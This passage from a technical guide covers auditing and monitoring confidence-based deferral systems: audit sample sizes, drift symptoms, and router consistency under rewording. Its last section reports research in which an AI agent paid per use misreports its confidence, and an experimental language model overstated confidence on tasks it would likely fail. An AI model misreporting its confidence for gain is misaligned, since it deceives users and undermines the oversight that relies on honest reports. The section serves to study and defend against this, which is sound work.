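Nobody reviews the answers that the system keeps, so errors among them can increase unnoticed. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that scores and old labels can't rule this out. Unless the operator assumes a limit on how fast the error rate can change, the same records are compatible with a current error rate of zero or 100% among automated decisions. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, describes the same problem with rules that release product changes automatically. Once such a rule acts alone, nobody measures the results of the changes it releases, and the tests that continue on other changes can look the same as before.

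The operator should begin by auditing a random sample of the kept answers. Someone has to determine the right answer to each, preferably before seeing the model's answer.

The next check is to send the delegate a small random share of the tasks on which the first model is confident. This shows whether the delegate would do any better on them, whereas the audit shows only how often the first model is wrong. If the system normally keeps 700 tasks a day, sending 2% of them gives the delegate 14 tasks on top of the usual 300. These should go into the ordinary queue unlabeled, since people may make less effort on tasks they know the model handled with high confidence.

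The third check is to track the deferral rate and the distribution of scores, which the operator can do every day because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. If a system normally defers 30% of 1,000 daily tasks, the rate will usually vary by chance between 27% and 33%, so a rate of 36% almost certainly means something has changed. A steady rate is much less informative. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that a deferral rate gives no information about what happens to the deferred cases.

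The operator should re-estimate the accuracy of both the first model and the delegate in each band of scores, as in the original pilot. Any overall figure should give extra weight to the sampled confident tasks. If the operator has the right answers for 2% of the confident tasks and for all the other tasks, each sampled confident task counts as 50. In the upgrade example, the new estimates would show that the first model's accuracy in the lowest band had risen from 38% to 90%, while the delegate's had stayed at 95%.

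Audit results become less reliable with age, especially in areas such as fraud, where the correct answer may not be known for weeks. Deng's method adds an allowance for this to the upper bound on the error rate. Suppose the limit is 2%, the audited cases are six weeks old on average, and the operator assumes that the error rate rises by at most 0.1 points a week. The allowance is then 0.6 points, so the audit's upper bound must be at most 1.4%.

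Audits also use some of the time that automation saves. In one of Deng's simulations, the system automated 84% of decisions, but people still reviewed 24% of all cases, and audits made up about a third of those reviews. Too few audits delayed automation, while too many increased the total work.

### How many answers to audit

Suppose the error rate among kept answers has been 1% and the operator wants to know if it rises to 2%. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.02, the standard approximation for the number of audited answers is

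n = [(1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

which gives about 790. The exact calculation gives about 850, because errors come in whole numbers. The expected number of errors in 850 answers is 8.5 at the old rate and 17 at the new one, and the operator should raise the alarm at 14 or more. A 90% chance of detection takes about 1,200 answers.

If the system keeps 700 answers a day and the operator audits 5% of them, 850 audits take 24 days. Larger changes are much quicker to detect. Detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes about 110 audits, or just over three days.

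A smaller audit can sometimes show that the error rate is still low. By the formula in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), 149 audited answers with no errors give 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%. But if the true rate is 1%, an audit of that size finds no errors only 22% of the time, so it usually can't show that the rate is below 2%.

These numbers assume perfect auditors. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) shows that the sample has to be larger when graders miss some errors. If auditors notice only 80% of them, detecting the rise from 1% to 2% takes about 1,060 answers instead of 850. Marking correct answers as wrong is a bigger problem, because if auditors also do this to 1% of correct answers, an unchanged error rate of 1% looks like nearly 2%. A delegate who is wrong 5% of the time therefore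 can't do this audit alone, and someone more reliable has to settle the disagreements.

The calculation also assumes that the operator looks at the result once, after all 850 audits. Checking after every few answers and stopping at the first bad result would cause more false alarms. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) avoids this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the operator checks them. A simpler option is to audit in separate batches and accept some false alarms. With monthly batches and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

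### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | What confirms it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High deferral rate, little gain | Deferred tasks are hard for both | Both answerers do badly in the lowest score band | Find a better delegate or refuse these tasks |
| High deferral rate, gain shrinks after an upgrade | The first model has nearly caught up with the delegate | Both do well in the lowest band | Lower the threshold or stop deferring |
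| Very low deferral rate, few errors in the audit | Tasks are uniformly easy | The first model is accurate in every band | Keep the first model's answers and continue a small audit |
| Very low deferral rate, many errors in the audit | The score is overconfident | Confidence is well above accuracy | Recalibrate or raise the threshold; replace the score if it also ranks tasks badly |
| Gain no better than random deferral | The score is uninformative, or tasks are equally hard | AUROC is near 0.5 | Try another score; if none helps, choose one answerer for all tasks |
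| Gain worse than random deferral | The delegate struggles with the same tasks | The score predicts the delegate's errors too | Change the delegate or fit a rule to its results |
| Deferral rate rises, accuracy in each band is unchanged | More hard tasks are arriving | The mix of task types has changed | Keep the threshold and add capacity |
| Deferral rate changes after a model update, AUROC is unchanged | The scores have shifted | Stored tasks get different scores from the new version | Set the threshold again on those tasks |
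| Errors rise among kept answers, deferral rate is steady | Confidence has lost its meaning on new inputs | Errors cluster in unfamiliar kinds of task | Defer those kinds until there are enough labels to recalibrate |

A very low deferral rate can have two causes, which look the same until someone audits the answers the system kept. A gain no better than random can also have two causes, and repeated attempts at the same tasks, as in the pilot, help to tell them apart.

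*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings, and none beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same cost. The worst was 10.5 points less accurate. The routers' choices had little to do with how hard a query was. But the researchers also built a router that did send harder queries to the stronger model, and it was no better than random either, because there was little to gain from choosing between two good models. A router that does no better than random therefore doesn't necessarily have a faulty score.

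Resetting the threshold after an update is enough only if the new version ranks tasks about as well as the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) notes that two items with the same old score can have different new scores, in which case no conversion of the old scores can recover the new order. The operator then has to run the stored tasks through the new version to test its ranking.

### Rewording the same request

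A system may defer a request worded one way but answer the same request worded another way. In *When is Routing Meaningful?*, Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026) measured how often routers choose the same model when a query changes but its meaning doesn't. They made five variants of each query, with typing errors, synonyms, different syntax, a full paraphrase or irrelevant extra text.

On RouterBench, which has 11 models, a language model acting as the router chose the same model for about 59% to 62% of the variants. Uniform random choice would give 9%. Agreement rose to between 66% and 74% with a smaller, more varied set of models, though fewer options also make agreement by chance more likely. Typing errors disrupted the choice about as much as full paraphrases did.

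Routers that copied the best choice for similar past queries did worse on a different benchmark, which used invented specialists instead of real models. They were accurate on the original queries but fell almost to chance on reworded ones. Huot and colleagues caution that these specialists had unrealistically sharp boundaries, so the effect may be weaker with real models.

None of these routers used a confidence threshold, but an operator can apply the same test to a system that does by rewording a few hundred requests and counting how often the decision stays the same. That rate needs to be compared with chance. If a system defers 30% of requests, two unrelated decisions agree 58% of the time, so 60% agreement would be very poor.

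Borderline cases are probably the least stable. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), models judged whether certain requirements were checkable. After neutral rewording, Claude Opus contradicted itself on 33% of borderline cases and 5% of clear ones. GPT-4o did so on 44% of borderline cases and 7% of clear ones.

A changed decision doesn't necessarily make the system less accurate. *The Routing Plateau* reports that leading routers can disagree on up to 70% of queries while their accuracy typically differs by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, because each gets right some queries that the other gets wrong. In *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026), corrupting 30% of the characters in each query lowered the routers' accuracy by only about 1 to 1.4 points. Inconsistent decisions are a bigger problem when people expect equal treatment, or when someone can reword a request until the system answers it without review.

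### When the party reporting confidence gains from misreporting it

All the checks so far assume that bad scores are unintentional. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user relies on it, even if it fails. The agent knows its chance of success on each task and reports either high or low confidence. The user can then pay the agent or do the task herself, which takes more effort but always works.

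The earlier cost-based threshold formula applies here, with the user treated as a delegate who is never wrong. If success is worth 10, her own effort costs 4 and the agent's fee is 1, she does better relying on the agent when its chance of success is above 1 − (4 − 1)/10, or 0.7. An honest agent would report high confidence only on tasks where its chance of success is above this threshold.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a two-round game, because the agent would gain by misreporting its confidence. A user who believes every report blames bad luck for any failure after a high-confidence report, so the agent can claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation. In many cases, the more the user trusts the agent, the more often it overstates its confidence. The agent can also gain by understating its confidence, but only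 if the user believes that most agents are dishonest. Understating protects its reputation because the user never sees it fail on a task she does herself.

The researchers then put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They also gave it real mathematics questions without telling it its chances:

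| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Confidence on right answers minus confidence on wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

With a threshold of 0.9, the incentive to misreport would have doubled the error rate on kept answers, from 13% to 26%. Recalibration could correct the average overconfidence, but it couldn't restore the lost difference in reported confidence between right and wrong answers. Arghal and colleagues estimate that a user who took the reports in the first experiment at face value would lose 68% of the benefit of having an honest agent. About 71% of that loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how the agent misreported.

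The experiments used one model with an explicit incentive and a simulated user, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in practice. The risk of overstated confidence is clearest when a supplier reports the confidence and charges for each answer the system keeps. A supplier that also sells the more expensive delegate could instead gain by reporting low confidence, which would cause unnecessary deferrals.

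An operator can reduce the risk by calculating the confidence score independently, for example from repeated samples, and by auditing many answers together. A single wrong answer at 90% confidence could easily be bad luck. But if confidence is reported accurately, about 10 of every 100 audited answers at that level should be wrong, and 26 errors would be far too many to explain by chance.
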